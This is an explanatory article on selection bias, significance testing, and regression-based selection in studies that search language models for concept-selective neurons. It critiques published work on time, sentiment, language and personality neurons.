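# Selection bias and significance testing in the search for interpretable neurons in language models

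## What it means to find a concept-selective neuron

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, each with a numerical value that changes with the input. To understand how such models work, researchers have tried to attach meanings to individual neurons. A concept-selective neuron is one whose value differs reliably between inputs that involve a concept and inputs that don't, or varies with the concept's value, for example by rising as a number in the input gets larger. Researchers have reported such neurons for sentiment, time, grammar, personality traits and hallucination.

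Researchers usually find concept-selective neurons by scoring every neuron in the model and keeping the ones with the best scores. Statisticians have long distrusted searches of this kind because the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is, and sometimes its score is entirely due to chance.

### Neurons, layers and activations

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this list the residual stream. In the transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In outline, the feed-forward block expands the token's list into a longer hidden list, applies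 a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each position in the longer list is a neuron, and the number there for a given token is the neuron's activation.

According to the documentation for Google's Gemma library, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has a residual stream of 2,560 numbers and 34 layers, each with 10,240 feed-forward neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched this pool of 348,160 neurons in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a 100-token prompt produces about 35 million activations.

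Some researchers use "neuron" more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, including each of the 768 numbers that a layer of BERT passes on. "Unit" is a better word for this wider class, since it leaves "neuron" for the feed-forward coordinate. The distinction matters when comparing counts between studies.

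### From the sentiment neuron to the present

The best-known early case predates the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network read text one byte at a time and had a state of 4,096 units, one of which separated positive from negative film reviews. OpenAI credited this unit with "almost all of the sentiment signal" in its announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) made the search systematic. They trained a classifier to predict linguistic labels from a model's activations and ranked the units by the size of their weights in it. Their examples include units for months, negation and numbers. Nine of the ten words that most activate the month unit are months,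 and the other is "presidential". Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the ranking to BERT and other models of the time in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*.

Researchers have continued to report new types of concept-selective neurons. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, reported "temporal-preferential" neurons, and *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) looked for key neurons in grammar. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) traced emotion neurons back to Radford and colleagues, and Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, reported neurons for the Big Five personality traits. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reported neurons for the agent, time, location and manner of an action, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined neurons tuned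 to numbers and neurons selective for Chinese.

### The usual study, step by step

In a typical study, researchers choose a contrast, record activations, score every neuron, apply a cut-off, describe the neurons that pass and then intervene on them. The search for time neurons by Li and colleagues clearly illustrates every step before the intervention.

They gave each model every value from 1525 to 2524 twice, once after the word "Year" and once after the word "Number". Since the digits match, any systematic difference in activation has to come from the label. But the scores alone can't show whether a neuron has to do with time or only carries some trace of the word "Year".

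They recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron at the last token, in ten open models of roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters. A neuron had to meet three criteria to pass. Its Cohen's d, the difference between its average activations under the two labels divided by the spread of the activations, had to be above 2. Its p-value from a t-test, corrected for the number of neurons tested, had to be below 0.0001. It also had to be more active under "Year" for more than 95% of the thousand values. Typically, between 0.67% and 1.71% of a model's neurons passed. In a model the size of Gemma 3 4B, that would be about 2,300 to 6,000 neurons.

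Other studies select units by rank. To map where personality neurons lie, Harada and Hamada took the 1,000 highest-scoring units for each of five traits. This method would also have selected 1,000 units for each of five randomly assigned labels.

Describing the neurons usually means reporting where they are and how their activation varies. Li and colleagues found theirs concentrated in the middle and later layers. When they averaged the 1,000 neurons with the largest d, activation in several models was lowest at a particular year and rose on both sides of it. They also fitted activation to the logarithm of the distance from 2025 in each layer, and showed the best-fitting layer for each model. In Qwen2.5-72B, layer 71 reached an R² of 0.756 for past years, so the curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation. Because they selected the best layer after already selecting the neurons,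 the fit in a typical layer is probably worse.

Intervention means changing the chosen neurons while the model runs and observing the effect. The most common form is ablation, which sets their activations to zero or to their average. Harada and Hamada instead set units to the 99th or 1st percentile of their usual range to see whether the model would assign a questionnaire item to a different trait.

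### Prediction, localisation and use

"These neurons encode time" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Finding concept-selective neurons can mean finding neurons whose activations predict whether the concept is present. To support this, a researcher needs good accuracy on inputs that weren't used to choose the neurons. It can also mean that the concept is localised in these neurons, so that they carry it and others don't carry it equally well. Showing this requires comparing their accuracy with that of an equal number of random neurons, or of all the neurons that remain once the chosen ones are removed. Or it can mean that the model uses these neurons, so that its output depends on them. Testing this requires intervening on them and then doing the same to other neurons, since damage almost anywhere may do some harm. Cavus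 and colleagues distinguish much the same three claims, which they call detection, localisation and causal control.

The sentiment neuron illustrates the difference between showing that a unit predicts a concept and showing that the model's information about the concept is localised there. A threshold on this neuron's value classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that nearly all the model's information about sentiment was in this one unit. That doesn't follow, because one unit can predict about as well as the full set even when many other units carry the same information.

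Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, compared the sentiment neuron with other units. When they deleted it from the features and retrained the classifier, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.28% to 91.77%, and accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short review sentences, rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random units each, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron alone. The deletion result is stronger evidence, because this second test compares 100 units with one. They also found other single units that rivalled the sentiment neuron.

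When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme during generation, the model wrote reviews with the matching sentiment, though some of the negative ones still contained cheerful sentences. This shows that the unit can steer the output, but not that the model relies on it when its value isn't fixed. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion experiment doesn't settle that question either, because they removed the unit from the classifier and left the language model intact.

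Concepts also vary in how localised they are. Durrani and colleagues kept the top-ranked fifth of BERT's units, zeroed the rest, and measured their classifier's accuracy. For parts of speech it was 90.2%, against 28.5% with a random fifth. For a harder task, labelling each word with its syntactic role, the figures were 75.1% and 71.1%. With all units available, accuracy was high on both tasks (96.0% and 92.2%), so those figures alone would not have revealed the difference. The ranking picks out a distinct group of units for parts of speech but barely does so for syntactic roles.

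A neuron can also predict a concept well without mattering much to the model's output. Dalvi and colleagues removed units from a translation model in two orders. Translation suffered less when they started with the units that best predicted linguistic labels than when they started with the units that recurred across independently trained models. Harada and Hamada could shift the prediction of a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, to the intended trait in over 80% of trials for some traits. The labels the model itself generated shifted by roughly half at most, and the changes often spilled over into untargeted traits. Because the probe is not part of the model, changing its prediction is weak evidence about how the model uses its neurons.

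Ablating neurons selective for a concept can even improve a model's performance on that concept. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, zeroing the weights of the Agent neurons lowered the score for agents by 2.9% in the smallest model but raised it by 14.4% in a larger one. Further training after the ablation could have let the remaining weights compensate, but a gain that large is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the larger model needs those neurons to recognise agents.

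### Significance, size and luck

In the scoring step, the null hypothesis for a neuron is that its activation has no relation to the concept. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A false positive is a neuron that passes the test although it has no relation to the concept. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty unrelated neurons will pass a sound test. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a relation that exists.

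Effect size measures how large the difference is between a neuron's activations with and without the concept, while the p-value measures how hard that difference would be to explain by chance. As the sample grows, the p-value for a real difference typically shrinks even if the effect size stays the same. For example, a neuron with a d of 0.1 is nearly useless for telling whether the concept is present, because its activations with and without the concept overlap by about 96%. With 1,000 inputs on each side, a t-test would typically give it a p-value of about 0.025. With 10,000 on each side, the p-value would typically fall below one in a hundred billion, although the activations would overlap just as much.

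Small samples have the opposite problem, because tests on them often miss real differences. With 20 inputs on each side, a neuron with a moderate difference, a d of 0.5, passes a 0.05 threshold only about one time in three. Raising that to four times in five takes 64 inputs on each side, and the much stricter thresholds that neuron searches need require even more. A search that finds no selective neuron may therefore have used too few inputs to detect one that exists.

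Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predicted false answers, and the share of trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, with a p-value below 0.001. The drop is very unlikely to be chance, but it is 2.4 percentage points, which they call modest. When they suppressed random neurons from the same layers, the model answered 48.2% correctly, so the choice of neurons accounts for about one point of the drop. The p-value doesn't apply to that one-point difference, because the test compared the suppressed model with the untouched one.

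All of this assumes that the researcher picked the neuron before looking at the data. Coin tosses show why this matters. If someone tosses 1,000 fair coins ten times each, any one coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads every time, so on average about one coin will do it, and the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Somebody who saw only that coin's tosses would calculate a p-value of about 0.001 and conclude, by the usual standards, that the coin is biased. That calculation is correct for a coin chosen in advance but not for one chosen because it landed heads ten times, and this error is selection bias. If the same coin were tossed ten more times, it would land heads about five times on average, like any other fair coin.

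Selection also inflates real effects. Suppose all 1,000 coins are biased and land heads 60% of the time. If each is tossed ten times, about six will land heads every time. Someone who picks out those six and reports only those tosses will make it look as if the coins always land heads, but in new tosses they will land heads about 60% of the time. Choosing neurons and measuring them on the same inputs, which statisticians call double dipping, is the same mistake.

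Searching more neurons produces more chance findings. If every neuron in Gemma 3 4B were a fair coin tossed ten times, we would expect 340 of them to land heads every time. Corrections for multiple testing, like the one Li and colleagues applied, are meant to exclude such results. Retesting the selected neurons on new data also exposes results that are due to chance, but not those with a systematic cause. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "Year" will keep doing so however many new years are tested.

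## Testing neurons one at a time

The simplest way to search a model for a concept is to score each neuron separately. The researcher records the neuron's activations on inputs with the concept and on inputs without it, then uses a formula to reduce the two sets of activations to one number. Sajjad and colleagues point out that this misses groups of neurons that carry a concept only in combination. But the method needs little enough computation to run on every neuron in a model, which probably explains why it is so common.

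| Score | Formula for one neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample t | (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀) | p-value |
| Paired t | D / (s_D / √n) | p-value |
| Cohen's d | (m₁ − m₀) / s | effect size |
| Correlation r | covariance of activation and concept value / product of their standard deviations | effect size and p-value |
| Average precision | mean, over the inputs with the concept, of the precision at each one's rank | ranking |
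| LAPE | −Σ qₖ ln qₖ, summed over languages k | ranking |

Here m₁ and m₀ are the neuron's average activations with and without the concept, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of inputs. In Cohen's d, s is the pooled standard deviation. In the paired test, D is the average within-pair difference across n pairs, and s_D is the standard deviation of those differences.

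### Differences and correlations

A t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error, which is roughly how much that difference would vary if the researcher drew new inputs of the same kind. The further the result, t, is from zero, the smaller the p-value. With a few hundred inputs, a t of 2 gives a p-value of about 0.05, and a t of 5 gives a p-value of about one in a million.

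The paired version suits contrasts in which every input has a partner, such as the same number after "Year" and after "Number". It tests the differences within pairs, so whatever the partners share cancels out, which can make it much more sensitive. If a neuron's activations on the paired inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the paired t is about three times the two-sample t for the same data.

For a concept with a numerical value, researchers usually correlate the neuron's activation with that value or fit a straight line to it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* did this with the prompt "The number is n", for n from 1 to 40. A correlation r converts to a t-value by t = r√((N − 2)/(1 − r²)), where N is the number of prompts, and testing the slope of a fitted line gives the same t. With 40 prompts, an r of 0.5 gives a t of about 3.6. Since r measures how well a straight line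 fits, it can be close to zero for a neuron that responds strongly to 20 and weakly to everything else.

Researchers can also correlate a neuron's activation with a concept that is only present or absent, by coding the concept as 1 or 0. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish Herman Melville's prose from GPT-4's imitations of it, and computed a two-sample t, Cohen's d and this correlation for each neuron. These three statistics make nearly the same comparison, so doing well on all of them is hardly more evidence than doing well on one.

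### Scores that only rank

Average precision measures how well a neuron's activations rank inputs that have a concept above those that don't. The researcher sorts the inputs by activation, highest first, and at each input that has the concept computes the precision, which is the share of inputs so far that have it. If two of five inputs have the concept and they come first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is their mean, 0.83. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) scored every unit this way, using its highest activation in each sentence. The paper's rationale was that "given the large search space, certain classifiers will perform well on specific concepts". That is true, but in a search that large, some units would also perform well if their activations were random.

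Harada and Hamada used average precision to find their personality neurons, on 60 questionnaire statements, twelve for each trait. With so few statements, a neuron can score well by chance. A random ranking of the 60 puts a statement about the right trait above a statement about another trait half the time. But Llama 3 8B, their main model, has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and the best 1,000 of that many random rankings would each do so at least about 77% of the time. Their 1,000 neurons for a trait may well do much better than that, but we can't tell from their rank alone.

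Average precision also gives a very low score to a neuron whose activation drops whenever the concept appears, although that neuron is as informative as one whose activation rises. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) therefore kept both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring neurons for each language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) objected that this leaves it unclear how many to take from each end, and switched to the correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in activation lies between the groups. With only two groups, such as Japanese and everything else, the correlation ratio ranks neurons in the same order as the absolute value of an ordinary t-statistic, so it could be converted to a p-value, but researchers would still have to choose the cut-off.

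Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to compare a neuron's activity across several languages at once. They counted a neuron as active on a token when its activation function gave a value above zero, and recorded the share of tokens in each language on which it was active. Dividing each share by the sum of the shares gives the qₖ in the formula. Entropy is high when the qₖ are equal and low when one or two of them dominate. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of six other languages has a LAPE of about 0.47, whereas one that is equally active in all seven has the maximum, 1.95.

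The division removes the overall level of activity, so a neuron active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.01% of the rest would also score 0.47. Tang and colleagues excluded such neurons by requiring a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed 95% of all the activation probabilities they had measured. In LLaMA-2 70B this threshold was 0.515. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, about 23,000.

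LAPE does not test a null hypothesis, and its 1% cutoff is a choice. The cutoff would select a similar number of neurons in a model whose neurons all responded nearly equally to every language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to two other models, found it "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds", and used minimums of 0.531 and 0.554. Sampling error is a minor concern here because Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language.

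A more serious difficulty is that LAPE only registers whether an activation is above zero. If a neuron is always positive but much higher in English, or always negative but at a different level in English, LAPE can't detect the difference. Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages, and speculated that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer neurons specifically for it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) suggests LAPE's limitation as another explanation. The paper instead measured how much the full distributions of activations overlap between languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the English neurons chosen by LAPE did no measurable damage to the model's English, while suppressing those chosen by overlap did. Although this was a different model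 from Tang's, the result suggests that the low English count is at least partly due to the score.

### Sample size and effect size

With n inputs on each side, the two-sample t statistic equals the effect size d multiplied by √(n/2). A d of 0.1 gives a t of 0.7 with 100 inputs per side and 7.1 with 10,000. Most neurons' mean activations probably differ at least slightly between any two kinds of text, so a large enough sample will make nearly all of these differences significant.

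In Enkhbayar's search of the last eight layers of GPT-2 Medium, 27,122 of 32,768 neurons, or 83%, differed between Melville and the imitations at p < 0.05. With about 155 passages on each side, an effect size (d) of 0.22 is enough to reach that threshold. Only 853 neurons had a d above 1 in either direction, according to a table in the paper. The paper needs to be read with care because it gives the largest d as 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in the table. The 83% figure mostly reflects the sample size and the threshold, and is weak evidence of how many neurons specialise in literary style.

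Effect size and statistical significance are easy to confuse. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selected personality neurons using 1,000 pairs of texts per trait. One of its criteria, a d above 0.8, has the heading "Effect Size (Statistical Significance)". With 1,000 texts on each side, a d of 0.09 would already be significant at 0.05, and a d of 0.8 gives a t of about 18. The 0.8 cut-off is therefore a reasonable requirement that the effect be strong, not just significant.

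They found that d alone might let in too many neurons, so they also required a large difference in raw activation. This left 728 neurons for high Openness. NPTI, an earlier method that selects neurons by how often they are active, had changed 28,193 for the same trait. Changing either set could shift the model's apparent personality, so neither number is a reliable count of the neurons involved in Openness.

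### What counts as one observation

All these formulas assume that the n observations are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. They share a topic, an author and a style, and each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. If a neuron's activation is high at one token of a text, it will tend to be high at the others.

A standard correction divides the number of tokens by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tokens per text and ρ is the correlation between activations at two tokens of the same text. With 100 texts of 50 tokens each and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 5,000 tokens carry about as much information as 460 independent ones. A t-test that treats all 5,000 as independent gives a t about 3.3 times too large. A t of 5 from that test should have been 1.5, which is not significant even for a single neuron chosen in advance.

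Longer texts hardly help, because with 100 texts and a ρ of 0.2, the tokens are equivalent to at most 500 independent ones, however long the texts are. Doubling the number of texts doubles that equivalent number. This limit applies when the concept varies between texts, as language or style does. If the concept varies within a text, as parts of speech do, the researcher can compare tokens in the same text, which cancels out much of the shared variation.

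Enkhbayar avoided the crudest form of the problem by averaging each neuron's activation over a passage and testing the passages. But one set of passages comes entirely from a single story, *Bartleby, the Scrivener*, and the other from one model's imitations of it. Each passage also shares a quarter of its tokens with the next. Some 300 passages are good evidence that a neuron separates this story from these imitations, but a claim about literary prose would rest on only one work on each side. A neuron that responds to nineteenth-century spelling or to the clerks' names would pass the test.

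The right unit therefore depends on the claim. An ordinary language model gives essentially the same activations whenever it reads the same prompt, so chance enters only through the choice of inputs. A p-value supports generalising to other inputs drawn in the same way, but not across anything the researcher held fixed.

### The time neurons again

This matters for Li and colleagues, whose search for time neurons is otherwise among the more careful. They first asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from the present, much as people find it harder to tell large quantities apart. Li and colleagues compared three formulas for the distance between two years, and the one using logarithmic distance from 2025 predicted the ratings best in six of the twelve models. They then searched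 the ten open models for neurons that could explain the pattern.

To pass their filter, a neuron needed a d above 2, a corrected p-value below 0.0001 (from a paired t-test) and a higher activation under "Year" for more than 95% of the values. Any neuron that passes the first criterion also passes the second. The standard deviation of the paired differences can't be more than twice the pooled standard deviation, so with 1,000 pairs a d of 2 guarantees a paired t of at least 2 × √1,000 / 2, or about 32. The p-value for a t of 32 is so small that it stays below 0.0001 even after correction for millions of neurons. The second criterion would have been lenient by itself. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two conditions, a neuron with a d of only 0.1 would have a t of about 7 and would pass. The third criterion probably removes few neurons as well, because the digits are the same in both conditions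 and the activations should rise and fall together.

So the filter is essentially a strict cut-off on effect size. If the activations follow bell curves with equal spread, a d of 2 means the two curves overlap by about 32%. Luck in the choice of numbers can't explain a difference this large, so the neurons that passed do respond to the change from "Year" to "Number".

It's much less certain that the neurons respond to time. The 1,000 pairs cover many numbers, but they all contrast the same two words, "Year" and "Number". The p-values therefore support the conclusion that the neurons would also distinguish "Year: 1500" from "Number: 1500", but not that they would distinguish "born in 1874" from "page 1874". The study has a sample of only one such contrast in wording, so its data can't show how activation varies from one to another.

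A neuron could plausibly pass without representing time. It could carry a trace of the word "Year" itself, or it could respond to the likely end of the number. A year in this range is complete after four digits, whereas a number might well continue, so a neuron that helps the model predict what follows a finished number could be far more active under "Year". Li and colleagues' data can't distinguish these possibilities from a representation of time.

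### Which findings could come from the filter

About 1% of neurons passed in a typical model, but this share depends on the cut-offs. It would have been larger with a minimum d of 1 and smaller with a minimum of 3. The share might also be similar for other pairs of words. If the filter kept about 1% of neurons for "Price" against "Number", or for "Blue" against "Number", we would learn little about time in particular from the figure.

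Li and colleagues also found the neurons mostly in the middle and later layers, and concluded that time is a high-level, abstract feature. But the label comes before the digits, so its influence can reach the last digit only through the attention blocks, and that influence can build up over many layers. Almost any label word might produce a similar distribution across layers.

The filter can't have caused the dip around a particular year in the average activation of the 1,000 neurons with the largest d. Shuffling the thousand years, while keeping each pair together, would leave every neuron's d, t and consistency unchanged. The filter uses no information about which years are close to the present, so it can't favour neurons that dip in 2025 over neurons that dip in 1700.

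The filter may have influenced the width of the dip, though. Because d divides by the spread across years, the filter tends to select neurons whose activation varies little from year to year. A narrow dip adds less to that spread than a broad slope of the same height. For example, a logarithmic dip centred on 2025 has a little over half the spread of a straight slope covering the same range.

Even if the dip is real, it may not be specific to these neurons. Numbers close to 2025 are common in text and might produce unusual activations throughout the model, including under "Number". Li and colleagues also found a non-linear arrangement of years in three separate embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers for comparison, and took this to suggest that the pattern already exists in ordinary text. In that case, many neurons that failed the filter could show the dip too. Plotting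 the same neurons under "Number", and an equal number of rejected neurons under "Year", would show whether this is so, but Li and colleagues plot only the selected neurons under "Year".

The evidence for a logarithmic shape is weaker than the evidence for a dip. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithmic curve fits past years with an R² of 0.756, but it would fit about as well, with an R² of 0.77, if activation changed in a perfectly straight line from 1525 to 2024. We therefore can't use this R² to distinguish a logarithmic curve from a straight line, even before allowing for the choice of the best layer, and there is no straight-line fit to compare it with. The averaged curve reportedly looks compressed in the largest models, which is better evidence for the shape but only a visual impression.

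They fixed the reference year at 2025 for every model, so they at least could not adjust it to improve the fit. The years estimated from the similarity ratings were about 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B and 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B.

### Better contrasts and better tests

The most useful improvement would be to vary the words around the number. A search for time neurons could compare phrases that make 1874 a year ("Year: 1874", "It happened in 1874", "She was born in 1874", "since 1874") with phrases that don't ("Number: 1874", "page 1874", "room 1874", "PIN: 1874"). The PIN is a particularly helpful control because PINs normally have four digits, so a neuron that only responds to the end of a number should be as active there as it is for a year. A neuron that represents time should be more active for every year phrase than for any of the others.

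The test then has to treat phrases as the observations. The simplest method is to average each neuron's activation over all thousand values within a phrase and run the t-test on those averages, one per phrase. Texts can be compared the same way, after averaging over the tokens in each text. Statisticians call this clustering by phrase or by text. More elaborate models can separate the variation between phrases from the variation between years, but they can't make up for having only one phrase on each side of the comparison.

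This makes the test far more demanding. With ten phrases per side, a neuron needs a difference of about 2.2 times the spread between phrases to reach a p-value of 0.0001, before any correction for the number of neurons. With twenty per side, it needs about 1.4 times. An alternative is to shuffle the labels of the phrases and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. This also requires a fair number of phrases. With five per side, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can never be lower than about 0.004. With ten per side, there are 184,756.

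Matching the examples matters as much as having enough of them. For its language neurons, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* used parallel sentences in Chinese and English, so that a difference in topic couldn't be mistaken for a difference in language. Harada and Hamada's statements vary in wording, but each comes with the same instruction to name the trait it describes. At the last token, a neuron that helps produce the answer "Extraversion" could therefore score as well as one that represents extraversion. Asking a different question about the same statements, such as how long they are, would help to distinguish the two.

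Researchers can also test their chosen neurons on a second format. The 2026 audit compared each neuron's responses to the same numbers written as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"). Among neurons that were most active at a number in the middle of the range, the two response curves had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, and 0.01 in Qwen3-14B. The higher correlations suggest that these neurons respond to more than the digits themselves. But random neurons in the same models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the agreement between formats does not require special number neurons.

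## Choosing neurons together by regression

Scoring neurons one at a time can't show whether two high-scoring neurons carry different information or the same information. Regression accounts for this overlap by fitting all the neurons at once. Researchers train a probe to predict the concept from every neuron's activation, with a penalty that holds most of the weights at zero, and keep the neurons whose weights are not zero. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to select a set of neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, that predicts whether a model's answer is false. But the method chooses almost arbitrarily between neurons that carry the same signal, so a probe can predict well even if the neurons it uses are not special.

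### The penalty

The usual probe is logistic regression. It gives each neuron j a weight θⱼ, adds up an input's weighted activations, and converts the total into a probability p that the concept is present. Training looks for the weights that minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ₁ Σ |θⱼ| + λ₂ Σ θⱼ²

The first sum runs over the inputs, with y equal to 1 if the input has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. It is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The other two sums run over the neurons and penalise large weights. Some penalty is necessary because there are usually far more neurons than inputs. With 348,160 neurons and 2,000 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights would classify every training input correctly.

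The penalty is L1, or lasso, when λ₂ is zero and L2, or ridge, when λ₁ is zero. Dalvi and colleagues used the elastic net, which combines both penalties, for their ranking.

Only the L1 part of the penalty makes weights exactly zero. Moving a neuron's weight from zero to a tiny value ε adds λ₁ε to the L1 penalty, so the weight stays at zero unless moving it would improve the fit at a rate of more than λ₁. The same move adds only λ₂ε² to the L2 penalty, which is negligible for tiny ε, so with L2 alone almost every neuron gets some weight.

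Researchers can also fix the number of neurons in advance. A k-sparse probe has at most k non-zero weights. Testing every combination is infeasible, since there are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to choose ten neurons from 348,160. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes several shortcuts, such as ranking neurons by the difference between their average activations or by their weights in an L1 probe. The researcher then trains a new probe on only the top k neurons. The paper also proposes a search that is guaranteed to find the best set, but it is practical only for small k.

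### Why a non-zero weight is not a significance test

The penalty is not directly tied to the probability of a false positive, so a non-zero weight doesn't mean that the neuron passed a significance test.

If half of N inputs have the concept and all weights start at zero, a neuron can enter the probe only if N × |m₁ − m₀| / 4 is greater than λ₁, where m₁ and m₀ are its average activations with and without the concept. The formula doesn't include the standard deviation, so a neuron with large, noisy activations can be selected by chance, while a neuron that separates the inputs perfectly can be excluded because its activations are small.

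Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation removes differences in scale, but the regression can still select neurons by chance. With 1,000 inputs, the largest chance correlation between the concept and any of 348,160 unrelated neurons is about 0.15. A common software default for λ₁ is 1, but any value below about 70 would therefore select some neurons even if the labels were random.

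Researchers often choose λ₁ by how well the probe predicts new inputs. This protects against a useless probe, but the probe may still include a few irrelevant neurons if they barely reduce its accuracy. Calculating ordinary p-values for the selected neurons afterwards doesn't solve this problem, because those p-values are calculated as if the neurons had been chosen in advance.

A weight of zero doesn't show that a neuron is unrelated to the concept, since the neuron may just duplicate one already in the probe. The number of neurons selected also depends partly on the number of training inputs, because an L1 probe normally can't keep more neurons than it has inputs. With 2,000 inputs, it would keep at most 0.6% of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B, even if every neuron carried the concept.

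### Two neurons with the same signal

Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.95. In a sample of 200 inputs, A's correlation with the concept is 0.50 and B's is 0.48. The arithmetic is simplest for linear regression on standardised activations, with the penalty scaled so that the regression selects a lone candidate neuron if its correlation with the concept is above λ₁.

With λ₁ at 0.4, either neuron would be selected on its own. When both are included, A gets a weight of 0.10 and B gets zero, because B's covariance with what A leaves unexplained is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.385, just below the cut-off of 0.4. A moderate L2 penalty instead gives A and B weights of 0.18 and 0.16. An elastic net, which combines the two penalties, keeps both neurons, with weights of 0.04 and 0.02.

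The L1 probe's choice depends on a difference of 0.02 between two correlations, which is about one standard error with 200 inputs. If we resampled the inputs, the probe would keep B in roughly one sample in five, and in about half of those it would leave out A. If the two neurons were equally good, the probe would be equally likely to choose either.

The probe's predictions would hardly change, because A and B are nearly interchangeable. High accuracy is therefore compatible with an unstable list of neurons.

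Real models behave similarly. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, ranked the 768 units in a layer of BERT for parts of speech. The top units chosen with L1 and with the elastic net overlapped by up to 64%. The top units chosen with L2 overlapped by at most 29% with those from any other method, probably because L2 favours groups of correlated units.

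The L2 units still predicted parts of speech slightly better. A new classifier trained on the top 30 L2 units had an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the top 30 L1 units. Classifiers trained on random units reached 0.81 with 30 units and 0.92 with 100. A classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a list contains the right units.

### Ranking and probe quality

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) was probably the first paper to state this problem clearly. Earlier studies had ranked units with a probe, then trained the same kind of probe on the top k units and treated its accuracy as a measure of the ranking. But accuracy also depends on the probe, so a bad ranking tested with a strong probe can score higher than a good ranking tested with a weak one.

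They separated the two by combining every ranking with every classifier. One ranking came from the weights of a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues. Another came from a Gaussian probe, which models the activations as bell curves and adds whichever unit helps most at each step. A third, which they introduced, needs no probe and sorts units by the difference between their average activations. They used each ranking forwards and backwards, added a random one, and tested all seven with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. The tests covered 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, across nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT, 156 combinations in total.

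In almost half of these, every forward ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every backward ranking, as they should. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random units, or even with the units ranked worst, than the linear classifier did with its own top units, and sometimes the reverse happened.

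One reason was that more of the Gaussian classifier's success may have come from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov also trained the classifiers on labels assigned to words at random, which a classifier can learn only by remembering the words. Once the sets of units were large enough, the gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones was always smaller for the Gaussian classifier. With small sets of units, the linear classifier also did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

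The rankings still had some value. With the classifier held fixed, forward rankings generally beat random ones, which beat backward ones. A fair comparison between sets of neurons therefore uses the same classifier and the same number of neurons for each set.

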